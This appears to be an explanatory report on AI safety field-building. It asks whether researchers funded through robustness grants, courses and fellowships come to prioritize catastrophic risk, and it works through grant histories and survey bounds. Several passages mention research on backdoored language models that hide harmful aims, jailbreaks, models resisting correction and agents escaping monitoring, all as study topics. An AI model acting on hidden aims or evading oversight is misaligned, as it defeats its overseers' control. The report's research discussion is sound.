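# Do machine-learning researchers recruited through safety-adjacent work come to prioritize catastrophic risk from AI?

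## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Many of the people who fund and teach it worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. They want more machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, to work on that risk. Efforts to get more people working on a problem are called field-building, and in AI safety they include courses, grants, fellowships and events. Some of these programmes start with catastrophic risk, while others start with a technical subject that researchers already respect, in the hope that some will take up catastrophic risk later. The question is what share of those researchers do, and how much of that share the programmes caused.

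A doctoral student in computer science may be paid from a grant for work on adversarial robustness, the study of how models fail on inputs designed to fool them and how to prevent it. For example, Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended $114,000 to the University of California, Santa Cruz to support two graduate students in Cihang Xie's lab. It had earlier recommended $265,000 over three years for Xie's research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy listed both grants under potential risks from advanced AI, but a student in such a lab can work on attacks and defences every day without ever reading the funder's page about the grant.

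Five years later, the student may be working on catastrophic risk, for instance by testing whether a language model could help an amateur build a bioweapon. Or the student may still be working on robustness, or may have moved to capability work, which is research or engineering mainly aimed at making AI systems more powerful and uses many of the same skills. Some people with doctorates leave research altogether. A funder who hoped for the bioweapon tests might still be content with more robustness papers if those papers reduce catastrophic risk, whatever the student thinks about that risk.

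### Robustness, ML safety and catastrophic risk

In the standard laboratory version of adversarial robustness, an attacker starts with an input x that a model classifies correctly and looks for a change δ that makes the model give a wrong label. The size of δ, by some chosen measure, may not exceed a limit ε, which is written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. When ε is low enough, a person sees no difference between the two inputs. One popular demonstration alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it guacamole. Carlini (2025) had worked on such attacks for most of a decade and did not regret it, but in *Are large language models worth it?* he told an audience of language-model researchers that he knew nobody who cared about turning cats into guacamole. Practical adversarial attacks are closer to ordinary computer security. For example, a criminal may rewrite a piece of malware until the detector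 lets it through, with no need to keep the change small.

Machine-learning (ML) safety is a wider label. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines it as research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. The paper divides the field into four problems. Robustness means withstanding adversaries and freak events. Monitoring means detecting hazards, including trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that a chosen trigger activates. The paper's example is a face-recognition gate that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety means using machine learning against broader dangers such as cyberattacks.

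The early pages of that roadmap cover tilted stop signs, the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 2010 and the Boeing 737 MAX. A reader can accept nearly all of this without holding any view on human extinction. This is an example of *safety-adjacent framing*, which presents work to researchers as robustness, reliability, trustworthiness or ML safety, without making catastrophic risk the main reason for it. *Open framing* gives catastrophic risk as the reason for the work from the start. Many writers in the field use "existential risk", or "x-risk", to mean dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

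### Why begin with the technical subject?

The clearest statement of the rationale comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that released a free online course in 2022. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the organisers wrote that most existing resources assume a reader with "higher-than-average openness to AI x-risk", and that anyone who wants to bring in more machine-learning researchers cannot assume that openness.

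*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long technical agenda, is written mainly for AI researchers who already have some interest in existential safety, and making the case for that interest is explicitly not part of its primary goal. A document like that isn't aimed at a robustness researcher who finds the whole idea far-fetched.

A reader commenting on the review *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* wrote that the course has two audiences, people who already worry about existential risk and people who want only the technical content. The commenter argued that emphasizing the risk heavily might put off the technical group or make them less willing to recommend the course, and then fewer people would see the existential-risk material at all. The reviewer thought it might be better to drop the chapter on existential risk entirely, because it leaned on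 quotations from famous people without properly engaging with the arguments.

The case for safety-adjacent framing depends on how many researchers a programme attracts, multiplied by the share who later come to prioritize catastrophic risk. A gentle framing plausibly attracts more researchers, but if it lowers that share by a larger proportion, fewer researchers will shift overall. Organisers can easily count attendance, but the share who shift is unknown.

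One can also favour a broad framing without wanting to recruit. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and argues that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from another angle, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who reject the existential predictions. It proposes a more inclusive field. A robustness specialist who never thinks about extinction would be a full member of such a field. An organiser hoping to change researchers' priorities might use similar outreach, but would not count that specialist as a success, because their priorities had not shifted.

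The Center for AI Safety's course also shows that safety-adjacent and open framing are ends of a scale. It introduces existential hazards in its opening lecture and returns to them in its last section, with five technical sections in between. Nobody who finishes it has been spared the argument. The entry routes that later evidence covers sit at different points:

| Entry route | What the researcher learns before joining | When the catastrophic-risk argument arrives |
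|---|---|---|
| Robustness grant | A technical subject, perhaps with a line about AI safety | Possibly never |
| ML-safety course | A technical syllabus that lists existential risk among its topics | In the opening lecture, then at length near the end |
| Neutral interview invitation | A paid conversation about AI's benefits and risks | During the conversation |
| Openly risk-focused fellowship | Catastrophic risk as the reason the programme exists | In the application |

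The interview invitation is hard to classify because it can be the most neutral message of the four, with no mention of AI safety, but the researcher may hear the full argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk within an hour of starting the interview. A student on a robustness grant might not hear it for years. A study of framing therefore needs to record separately what a programme advertises and what it exposes people to.

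A single funder may also use both ends of the scale. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022, offered up to $1 million over two years and began with staff members' views on the risks from advanced AI. The staff thought researchers who understood those views would pursue the work more fruitfully. This gives a reason for open framing that is unrelated to attendance, because motive might affect which experiments a researcher chooses to run.

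### Belief, topic and job

A researcher who shifts towards catastrophic risk may change what they believe, what they study or where they work. Evidence of one change does not establish the others, as Nicholas Carlini's account of his own career shows.

In 2019 Carlini, then at Google, attended a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss the dangers of its language model GPT-2. He went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was now worried about the future of AI and had not been five years earlier, which is a large change of belief. He had co-written the ML safety roadmap in 2021, during those five years, but he did not change research topics then. In November 2025 he recalled that "two or three years ago" he was still spending almost all his time on adversarial examples, data poisoning and similar problems, so any real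 move came at least a year after the roadmap.

By the time of that talk he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. They include jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks might one day let someone use a model to make a bioweapon, which could cause mass death, so this work falls within catastrophic risk. Yet he mostly disagrees with the claim that superhuman AI will kill everyone, and he said he does not know how to do effective research on misalignment, the problem of models that act on harmful aims of their own. He would count as a successful recruit in a survey of research topics, but not in a survey of who accepts the extinction argument.

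Carlini's change of employer fits neither pattern. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind mainly because its leadership had made it hard to publish security research. He was moving to Anthropic, another developer of large AI models, to continue his research on adversarial machine learning. Someone who saw only his employment history might mistake the move for a conversion. His case shows that belief, topic and job can change at different times and for different reasons, but it doesn't test how a grant or a course affects a newcomer, because he was already an established researcher.

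Researchers can also change their beliefs without changing topic. A student who becomes convinced of the danger halfway through a thesis on image classifiers still has a thesis to finish. Money and fashion also influence what researchers study, so a change of topic doesn't always reflect a change of belief. The funder that paid for the Santa Cruz students offered roughly $40 million in a 2025 call for safety proposals, which Narayanan (2025) forwarded to a mailing list at Auburn University. It invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the subjects, and added that it had seen many researchers switch into safety research over the previous few years. The funder is well placed to know this, but it was describing changes of topic, and it didn't give the number of researchers who switched or the number who could have.

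Jobs are also a difficult measure because the result can depend on the date of the follow-up. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness. Madry went on to head OpenAI's preparedness team, whose task was to track, forecast and help protect against catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. That looks like the outcome a field-builder would want. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, though he would still do core safety work, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Connecticut. Fortune (2025) also described safety as a related part of the new role. A follow-up in June 2024 would have found him in charge of a catastrophic-risk team, but by August he held a post that many coders would mark as capability work, though his beliefs may not have changed.

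Even a researcher's team is an unreliable marker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. Anyone classifying researchers by job title would have to decide which account to accept.

Publications look like a firmer record of what researchers work on, but they may not show why. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of them, and catastrophic risks hardly appear. A researcher motivated entirely by preventing extinction and one who simply likes the mathematics can both publish an interpretability paper, and readers may not be able to tell their motives from the abstracts. The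 share of papers that count as safety work also depends on how "safety" is defined. Carlini skimmed the papers at a 2025 conference on language models and estimated that about 20% were adjacent to safety if he counted very generously, and around 10% if he did not.

### From a follow-up to an effect

A full answer would be the share of a programme's recruits who made a specified kind of shift by a specified date, minus the share of the same people who would have made that shift without the programme. Organisers can estimate the first share by asking recruits. Nobody can observe the second, the counterfactual, and this causes most of the problems with the evidence. A reported figure can therefore differ greatly from the programme's effect.

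Suppose a safety-adjacent course admits 40 doctoral students who work on robustness. Three years later, the organisers ask all 40 what they work on. Twenty-four reply, of whom 12 work on catastrophic risk, so the organisers truthfully report that half of respondents do.

Sixteen people have not answered. This is non-response, and the silent may differ from the rest. Write r for the response rate, here 0.6, and p for the positive share among those who replied, here 0.5. Let q be the positive share among the silent, which nobody knows. The true share for the whole group is then

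rp + (1 − r)q.

Since q must lie somewhere between 0 and 1, the true share must lie between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

For the invented course, this gives a range of 30% to 70%. The lower figure assumes that none of the 16 people who didn't respond work on catastrophic risk, and the upper figure assumes that all of them do. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gave the general version of this result, which he has developed since the late 1980s. The width of the range is 1 − r, the proportion of missing answers. A course a hundred times larger with the same response rate would have an equally wide range, so only a higher response rate or a further assumption can narrow it.

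The usual assumption is that answers are missing at random, meaning that people who didn't reply resemble those who did. This sets q equal to p and gives an estimate of 50%. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible for data of this kind. One example, discussed in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), is estimating how many homeless people have a home six months later. People who have found an address are presumably easier to find again, so the outcome affects whether the researcher gets an answer. Similarly, former students who have left research lose their university email accounts, and those with no good news for the organisers have less reason to reply.

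If we assume only that nonrespondents are no more likely than respondents to have shifted, q cannot exceed p, and the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. That assumption seems fair for most alumni surveys, but it is still a guess, because someone who shifted and now has a demanding job on a safety team may also ignore surveys.

Now suppose the organisers trace everyone and find that 16 of the 40 participants, or 40%, work on catastrophic risk. They also look up 40 robustness students who never applied to the course, and find that 4, or 10%, do. The course may explain only part of this gap of 30 percentage points, because people who apply to a safety course were probably more curious about the subject to begin with. Suppose 12 of the 40 participants, or 30%, would have ended up working on catastrophic risk anyway. The course then accounts for 10 points, from 30% to 40%. The other 20 points,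 from 10% to 30%, are a selection effect, which means they result from who joined rather than from what the course did.

Because of selection, the raw percentages of alumni in catastrophic-risk work also cannot settle which programme's framing works better. An openly risk-focused fellowship attracts applicants who are already partly persuaded, so its percentage should be high even if it changes nobody's mind. A robustness grant draws on people without that leaning, so its percentage could be far lower even if it changes more minds.

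The organisers of the invented course cannot learn that the counterfactual number is 12. All 40 students took the course, so what they would have done without it is missing for all of them. In the formula this is a response rate of zero, so the share who would have entered catastrophic-risk work anyway could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Since 40% of the students are now in that work, the effect of the course could be anything from a gain of 40 points to a loss of 60. A loss is conceivable because a course that makes robustness more attractive might keep people there who would otherwise have moved on to catastrophic-risk work. Tracing every student would not narrow this range. That requires information about similar people who did not attend, and Manski identifies perhaps one setting in which researchers agree that such people can stand in for the missing outcomes. It is an ideal randomised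 experiment, in which chance decides who takes part, everyone complies and every participant's outcome is recorded.

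## What did funders find when they looked back at grants to academic researchers?

Funders of AI safety research do not pick grantees by lottery, so they lack the randomised comparison that Manski describes. But they have records of whom they paid and why, and the later careers of many grantees are public. The longest record begins in 2015 with a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit. Open Philanthropy described these grants as the first set explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

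### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. The founders of DeepMind and heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a research programme, which drew almost 300 applications. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015), the institute's president, announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years.

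The competition's framing fell between safety-adjacent and open. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, mentioned public figures' fears of "potentially disastrous" consequences from powerful AI. It also quoted Tegmark's view that the *Terminator* scenario distracts people from the real issues. Applicants could see that the organisers worried about very powerful systems but were free to propose ordinary computer science.

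Several of the grant winners proposed projects that a researcher could carry out without a view on human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional society for AI, proposed algorithms that detect situations their designers didn't foresee, then act cautiously and ask a human for help. Benjamin Rubinstein planned software to find out how an attacker could evade a trained model or poison its training data. Fuxin Li wanted to understand why image classifiers fail after pixel changes too small for a person to see. Michael Wellman's project was about trading bots and financial crises.

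Other winners were already working on catastrophic risk. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, proposed toy models of agents that do not resist correction. The largest single award, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the money, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research centre. If someone now found that half of the 2015 winners worked on catastrophic risk, an unknown share of them would have been doing so before they received their grants.

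### What Open Philanthropy expected from its share

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 after deciding that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals. It expected benefits from the extra projects' research and, less tangibly, from supporting the field's first formal competition. Its staff wanted academics to feel that applying had been a good use of their time, and worried that rejecting talented applicants might leave them "demoralized or unmotivated" to do safety research later.

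That is a modest hope about future priorities. Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid putting people off, and it did not forecast how many grantees would come to prioritize catastrophic risk. Its main concern was that the research might turn out to be useless to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy also considered what would have happened without its money, though for projects rather than people. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, so the extra proposals would very probably have got nothing from the competition without Open Philanthropy. But it thought it fairly likely that some of the successful projects would have found money elsewhere. It did not consider this a major concern, because it also valued the effect on the wider field. This matters more for the question of who shifted, because a professor who would have run the same project on another grant did not change topic because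 of this one.

The lessons Open Philanthropy drew in 2015 were about running competitions. It had communicated badly with the institute over the public announcement, and it resolved to have people from the relevant academic field check the application process and messages to applicants in future competitions. Some applicants had not known what kinds of research were eligible. The organisers had also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application harder to justify. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds.

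Open Philanthropy suspected that these problems partly explained why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning later produced the systems that now cause most of the worry, so the first big attempt to interest mainstream academics may have missed many of the people whose priorities would later matter most.

The grantees had to report to the institute once a year. Open Philanthropy planned to discuss the reports, publish its impressions, and track publications and conference talks. It did not expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding, because their full benefits lay in the long-term growth of the field. It published an update in April 2017, about 19 months after most of the projects were due to start.

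Nineteen months is long enough to produce a few papers but too short to see a change of career, because most grantees were still being paid to do the work they had proposed, and a doctoral student hired in 2015 would normally not have graduated yet. Lists of publications would also have missed any change of belief. To detect one, the funder would have had to ask grantees about catastrophic risk before and after the grant.

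### Two later careers

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed in 2015 to lay the groundwork for AI systems that are safe by design. He named three obstacles: systems learn to match observable outputs but not the values behind them, they may fail badly in new conditions, and they cannot detect when their assumptions no longer hold. Open Philanthropy supported his research in 2017 and 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* lists the second award as $1.5 million over three years for work on "AI safety and alignment".

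His 2015 proposal was about reliable machine learning, but the first obstacle it described was already an alignment problem, illustrated by a self-driving car that passes its tests without understanding what people want from it. The later grant is therefore good evidence that he kept working in the area, but much weaker evidence that his priorities changed. The funder also hoped that the 2021 money would "build a pipeline for younger researchers to work on AI alignment". It expected his students to move into the field, but the grant description does not name them.

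Jacob Steinhardt took a different route. In 2015, when he was at Stanford, the institute awarded him $88,050 to organise a summer programme in applied rationality and cognition. By 2019 he was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 from Open Philanthropy, which let him pay students to work on robustness, value learning and related subjects. A follow-up that counted Steinhardt as a convert would almost certainly be wrong, because he was already involved when he won the 2015 award. His students are a better test, since some of them presumably came to Berkeley for the machine learning, but an evaluation that covers only the named professor leaves them out.

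### The robustness grants

In 2021 Open Philanthropy funded a group of adversarial robustness projects by both established professors and people at the start of their careers. It described each grant in nearly the same words, as supporting robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety". One grant also covered out-of-distribution generalization, which is how models cope with data unlike their training data. That grant is listed in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* by Good Ventures, a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy.

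| Recipient | University | First grant | Later grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
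| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |

The eight first grants total about $3.4 million. Shibani Santurkar, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, also received an early-career grant from the funder, which makes nine recipients.

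The wording suggests that Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for research. It had explained its reasoning more fully for an earlier gift of $100,000 to Stanford to support Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Machine-learning security tests how models perform in the worst case, and Open Philanthropy considered this a promising way to ensure models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalizes. It also thought Tramèr was a very strong student. By this reasoning, a grant can succeed even if the researcher never thinks about extinction.

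Madry, one of the grant recipients, set up OpenAI's preparedness team in 2023, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI called his later job on reasoning a "bigger role within the research organization", though Palazzolo thought it looked much less prominent. Madry has since left the company. His next step is a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a brief item based on a report in The Verge.

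Madry's three-year grant would still have been running when he started the preparedness team, so the timing fits the idea that safety funding drew him towards catastrophic risk, but it fits other explanations at least as well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the grant was made and before the team was formed, and it changed what many researchers thought was urgent, regardless of who funded them. OpenAI also had its own reasons to want a leading robustness researcher. Nothing on record shows that the grant influenced Madry's decision, and its effect on a professor of his standing was probably small.

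Kolter now has more formal power over catastrophic risk than almost any other academic. According to his own biography, he heads Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. The committee's four members can stop OpenAI from releasing a system they judge unsafe, such as one that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction (Associated Press interview with Kolter, in Fortune, 2025).

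His job has clearly changed, but his research topic has changed less. He lists safety, robustness and the security of language models among his research subjects, which continues the work Open Philanthropy paid for. His beliefs are harder to infer, because he could take catastrophic risk seriously as part of the job without ranking it above everything else. He told the interviewer that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here", and the committee also deals with problems such as badly designed chatbots that damage users' mental health.

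The junior recipients moved too. By September 2023 Santurkar was a researcher at OpenAI. The biography in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a talk by Santurkar (2023), describes the job as building safe and reliable machine-learning models. The talk is about whose opinions a model's answers resemble, which is not closely related to either robustness or catastrophic risk. The publication list *Dimitris Tsipras* includes the 2024 system card for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Large teams write these documents, so the listing does not show whether Tsipras tested for bioweapons or trained the model.

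So at least four of the nine recipients went on to work for OpenAI or to oversee it. The grants may have helped bring them to a company whose decisions affect catastrophic risk, but personal networks and the job market could explain most of the pattern. Santurkar took a doctorate under Madry, who was at OpenAI by 2023, and companies like OpenAI hire strong machine-learning researchers anyway.

Two recipients got further grants for much the same work. Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan, by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon, a larger sum to study adversarial examples, and renewed its support for robustness research in Xie's lab. It evidently did not require a move towards catastrophic risk before funding researchers again, and was willing to pay for good people to stay in robustness.

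If success means holding a post with explicit responsibility for catastrophic risk, at least two of the nine (22%), Madry and Kolter, have succeeded. The true number may be higher, because the duties of people inside companies are often private. Both were established professors when the grants were made, so they are poor evidence of how funding affects newcomers. There appears to be no published evaluation of the robustness grants as a group. An evaluation that covered the students in these labs would be more informative than the professors' careers, and Open Philanthropy could start with the names in its grantees' reports and budgets.

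### "Many researchers switch"

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, has made one general claim about movement into the field. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) says the funder had seen many researchers switch, but gives no names or source. The remark is not a research finding, though it was meant to attract applicants and it would be unfair to expect a footnote.

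If the funder knew of 60 such people, they would be a large share of 100 researchers who had seriously considered safety work, but a small share of the thousands who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. The word "many" fits both cases. It also covers both people who switched because of a grant and people who had already switched and then looked for one. Because people in the second group seek out funders, a funder meets researchers who switched and rarely hears from those who did not, so it is likely to overestimate how common switching is.

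The claim also depends on what counts as a switch. The call covers 21 research areas, and the first group is adversarial machine learning. Its topics include jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training, the standard defence in which developers train a model on attacks against it. A robustness specialist could work on several of these using most of the methods they already know.

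For example, in a traditional backdoor experiment, researchers plant a trigger in an image classifier and measure how often it produces the wrong label. In the version the funder wanted, they plant a backdoor in a language model that has been through safety training, then test whether standard alignment methods can find or remove it. The methods overlap heavily, but the purpose differs because the backdoor now represents a harmful aim that a future model might hide from its developers. A researcher who switches to the second kind of experiment has changed topic in a way that matters for catastrophic risk, but may not have changed any beliefs.

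The call was otherwise open. In it, the funder described its worry that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and escape human control, and warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to that worry. It also set a high bar for conceptual work about the risks themselves. Applicants therefore had to know the funder's argument and do relevant experiments, but they didn't have to agree with the argument or contribute to it.

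The claim is probably true in the weak sense that a fair number of people have changed topic. Madry, Kolter and Carlini are visible examples of robustness researchers who took on work related to catastrophic risk, and the growth of language models gave many others a reason to do the same. It remains unknown what share of researchers changed topic and what part grants played. Coefficient Giving's career surveys are relevant to the question about grants, because respondents report what influenced them.

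Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, makes a case for funding academics that hardly depends on anyone changing their mind. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that academics are an underused resource, because the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial incentives to do basic safety science. The programme's name is safety-adjacent, but its agenda includes forecasting misalignment and overseeing systems with superhuman abilities. It lists more than 40 projects, from "Formal Verification of Software" to "Preventing Reward Hacking at Inference-Time with Reinforcement Learning". The list doesn't include what the researchers worked on before their grants or what they have done since.

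Kolter was also in the same programme, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*. If each of his funders counted him as someone it had helped into safety research, a reader adding up their reports would count him twice.

### When only the label changes

Grantees can also make a funder's record look better than it is by describing existing work in new terms. For example, a lab that has studied model failures for years might win a safety grant by adding an opening paragraph about powerful AI to its proposal and keeping the same experiments. The funder might then count the lab's next papers as new safety research because their abstracts mention AI safety. If the experiments would have happened anyway, the field has gained little, and the lab can spend the money it would have used for them on something else.

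None of this requires dishonesty. André Platzer stated openly in his 2015 proposal that he would extend KeYmaera, a tool he had already built for checking the safety of systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, to handle designs with more AI in them. That was a sensible use of his expertise, and the funders knew what they were getting. Li wanted confidence estimates that could stop a robot from making a dangerous move, but also training methods that would make deep learning more automatic. Someone classifying grants could file his project under either robustness or capability work.

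The terms of a competition may encourage researchers to relabel existing work. In 2015 applicants faced long forms and modest awards, and some did not know which research was eligible. Under those conditions, designing a new project takes a lot of time for an uncertain return, and adapting one already under way takes much less. Narrower calls make relabelling harder, because old image-classifier experiments are difficult to pass off as a test of whether language-model agents can escape monitoring. But narrower calls also exclude the newcomers that broad calls are meant to attract.

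A funder could look for relabelling by comparing a lab's papers from before and after the grant. In an invented example, a lab publishes ten papers a year and describes one of them as safety research before the grant and six afterwards. The funder removes the introductions, hides the dates and gives the methods and results to an independent reader, who judges three of the earlier papers and four of the later ones relevant to catastrophic risk. The number of papers labelled as safety research has risen by five but the number of relevant papers by only one, so the other four are relabelling.

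Even here, some of the new labels may be accurate. The reader found three relevant papers in the earlier year, but only one had been labeled relevant at the time. Labeling such papers correctly is harmless, but it is not a shift in the lab's research. The funder would also need to look at similar labs without grants. If their relevant papers also rose by one, perhaps because everyone had started to study language models, there is no sign that the grant added anything.

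A quicker check, for a single proposal, is for a reviewer to strike out every sentence about catastrophic risk and ask whether any experiment would have to change. At least one would in the language-model backdoor study, because there is less reason to test alignment methods without the worry about hidden aims. Most of the 2021 robustness grants would presumably fail the check because their experiments would stay the same. Open Philanthropy might not mind, since it was paying for robustness research anyway. Failing is a problem only when someone cites the grant as evidence that a researcher's priorities have changed.

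The best comparison group for the 2015 programme may be the rejected applicants in the institute's own files. About 260 applications failed. Because these applicants were interested enough in the subject to apply, they are far more like the winners than a random sample of computer scientists would be. If the rejected applicants later moved into catastrophic-risk work almost as often as the winners, the grants probably did little.

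The fairest comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the funding line. Open Philanthropy focused on those proposals at the final panel meeting because its money determined how many of them would be funded. Leaving aside Bostrom's centre, the average award was around $150,000, so $1,186,000 would have paid for about eight teams. If four of those eight later worked on catastrophic risk, compared with two of the eight just below the line, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be about 23 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

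Comparing all 37 winners with all 260 losers would cut the standard error to about 9 percentage points, if the percentages stayed the same. It would also bring back the selection effect, because the panel chose the proposals it considered strongest, and stronger researchers may have been more likely to have safety careers anyway. The funder said it could not share the rejected proposals publicly, but its staff or the institute's could still look up what became of the applicants.

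## What did the Open Phil AI Fellows go on to do?

Most of the professors who won those grants had settled on a research area before a safety funder paid them. Doctoral students are a better test because they still have most of their research choices ahead of them. From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy supported 41 doctoral students, in five yearly classes, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophic risk but let the fellows choose their own research, so their careers should be some guide to what able students do with such funding.

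### What the fellowship offered

Each year a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), the funding lasted through the fifth year of the doctorate, and the programme was open to students from any country working on any topic in AI. A student paid from a supervisor's grant usually has to work on something the grant covers. A fellow with several years of independent funding could change subject more easily if the supervisor agreed.

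Open Philanthropy called this freedom a "broad mandate". Fellows were to think through which research was likely to be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they thought would most improve the outcome of progress in AI (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2019). Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year. Its own view was that AI may eventually change civilization as much as farming or industry did, most likely for the better but with significant risks.

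A fellow could take the mandate seriously and still conclude that catastrophic risk was overblown. For example, a fellow who decided that fairer lending algorithms were the best available improvement would have been doing what the funder asked.

Open Philanthropy's selection criteria were narrower than the fellowship's mandate. It chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. Bergal (2021) used almost the same phrase in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which invited applications through a mailing list for women in machine learning. The phrase is broader than extinction risk and could also describe an interest in AI's effect on wages in 2060. But because Open Philanthropy selected for this interest, the fellows already differed from ordinary machine-learning students before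 they received any money.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost to Open Philanthropy | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | more than 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | more than 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,300,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | |

For 2021, the table uses the figures of five fellows and $1.3 million from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), because five fits the list of names. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) announces four fellows at a cost of about $1 million, but then describes five people.

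The five classes cost about $9 million, or roughly $220,000 per fellow. If one fellow in ten moved into catastrophic-risk work because of the fellowship, that would be about four people, at $2.2 million each. That looks expensive if recruitment was the only aim, but the money also paid for all the fellows' research.

The programme accepted fewer than 5% of applicants in 2019 and just over 1% in 2021. Selection was so competitive that many fellows would probably have had distinguished careers anyway, so their later achievements are weak evidence of the programme's effect.

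### What the fellows studied when they joined

Open Philanthropy published a short description of each new fellow's research. These descriptions are the closest thing to a baseline for telling who moved into alignment later, since a fellow who already worked on it at entry can't be counted as having moved.

This reference's own count groups the 31 fellows in the 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022 classes by the research topics in their descriptions. The first column contains fellows whose descriptions mention aligning AI with human values, goals or preferences, or learning what those are. The second contains the remaining fellows whose descriptions mention robustness, reliability, safety or interpretability. The third contains everyone else.

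| Class | Human values, goals or preferences | Robustness, reliability, safety or interpretability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The early classes seem to consist of promising machine-learning students, with a tilt towards reliability. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) describes Noam Brown as the creator of Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind and had been a founding member of its AlphaGo project. Jon Gauthier was building computational models of how people learn language. The safety-adjacent members included Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn in the real world with theoretical guarantees of safety.

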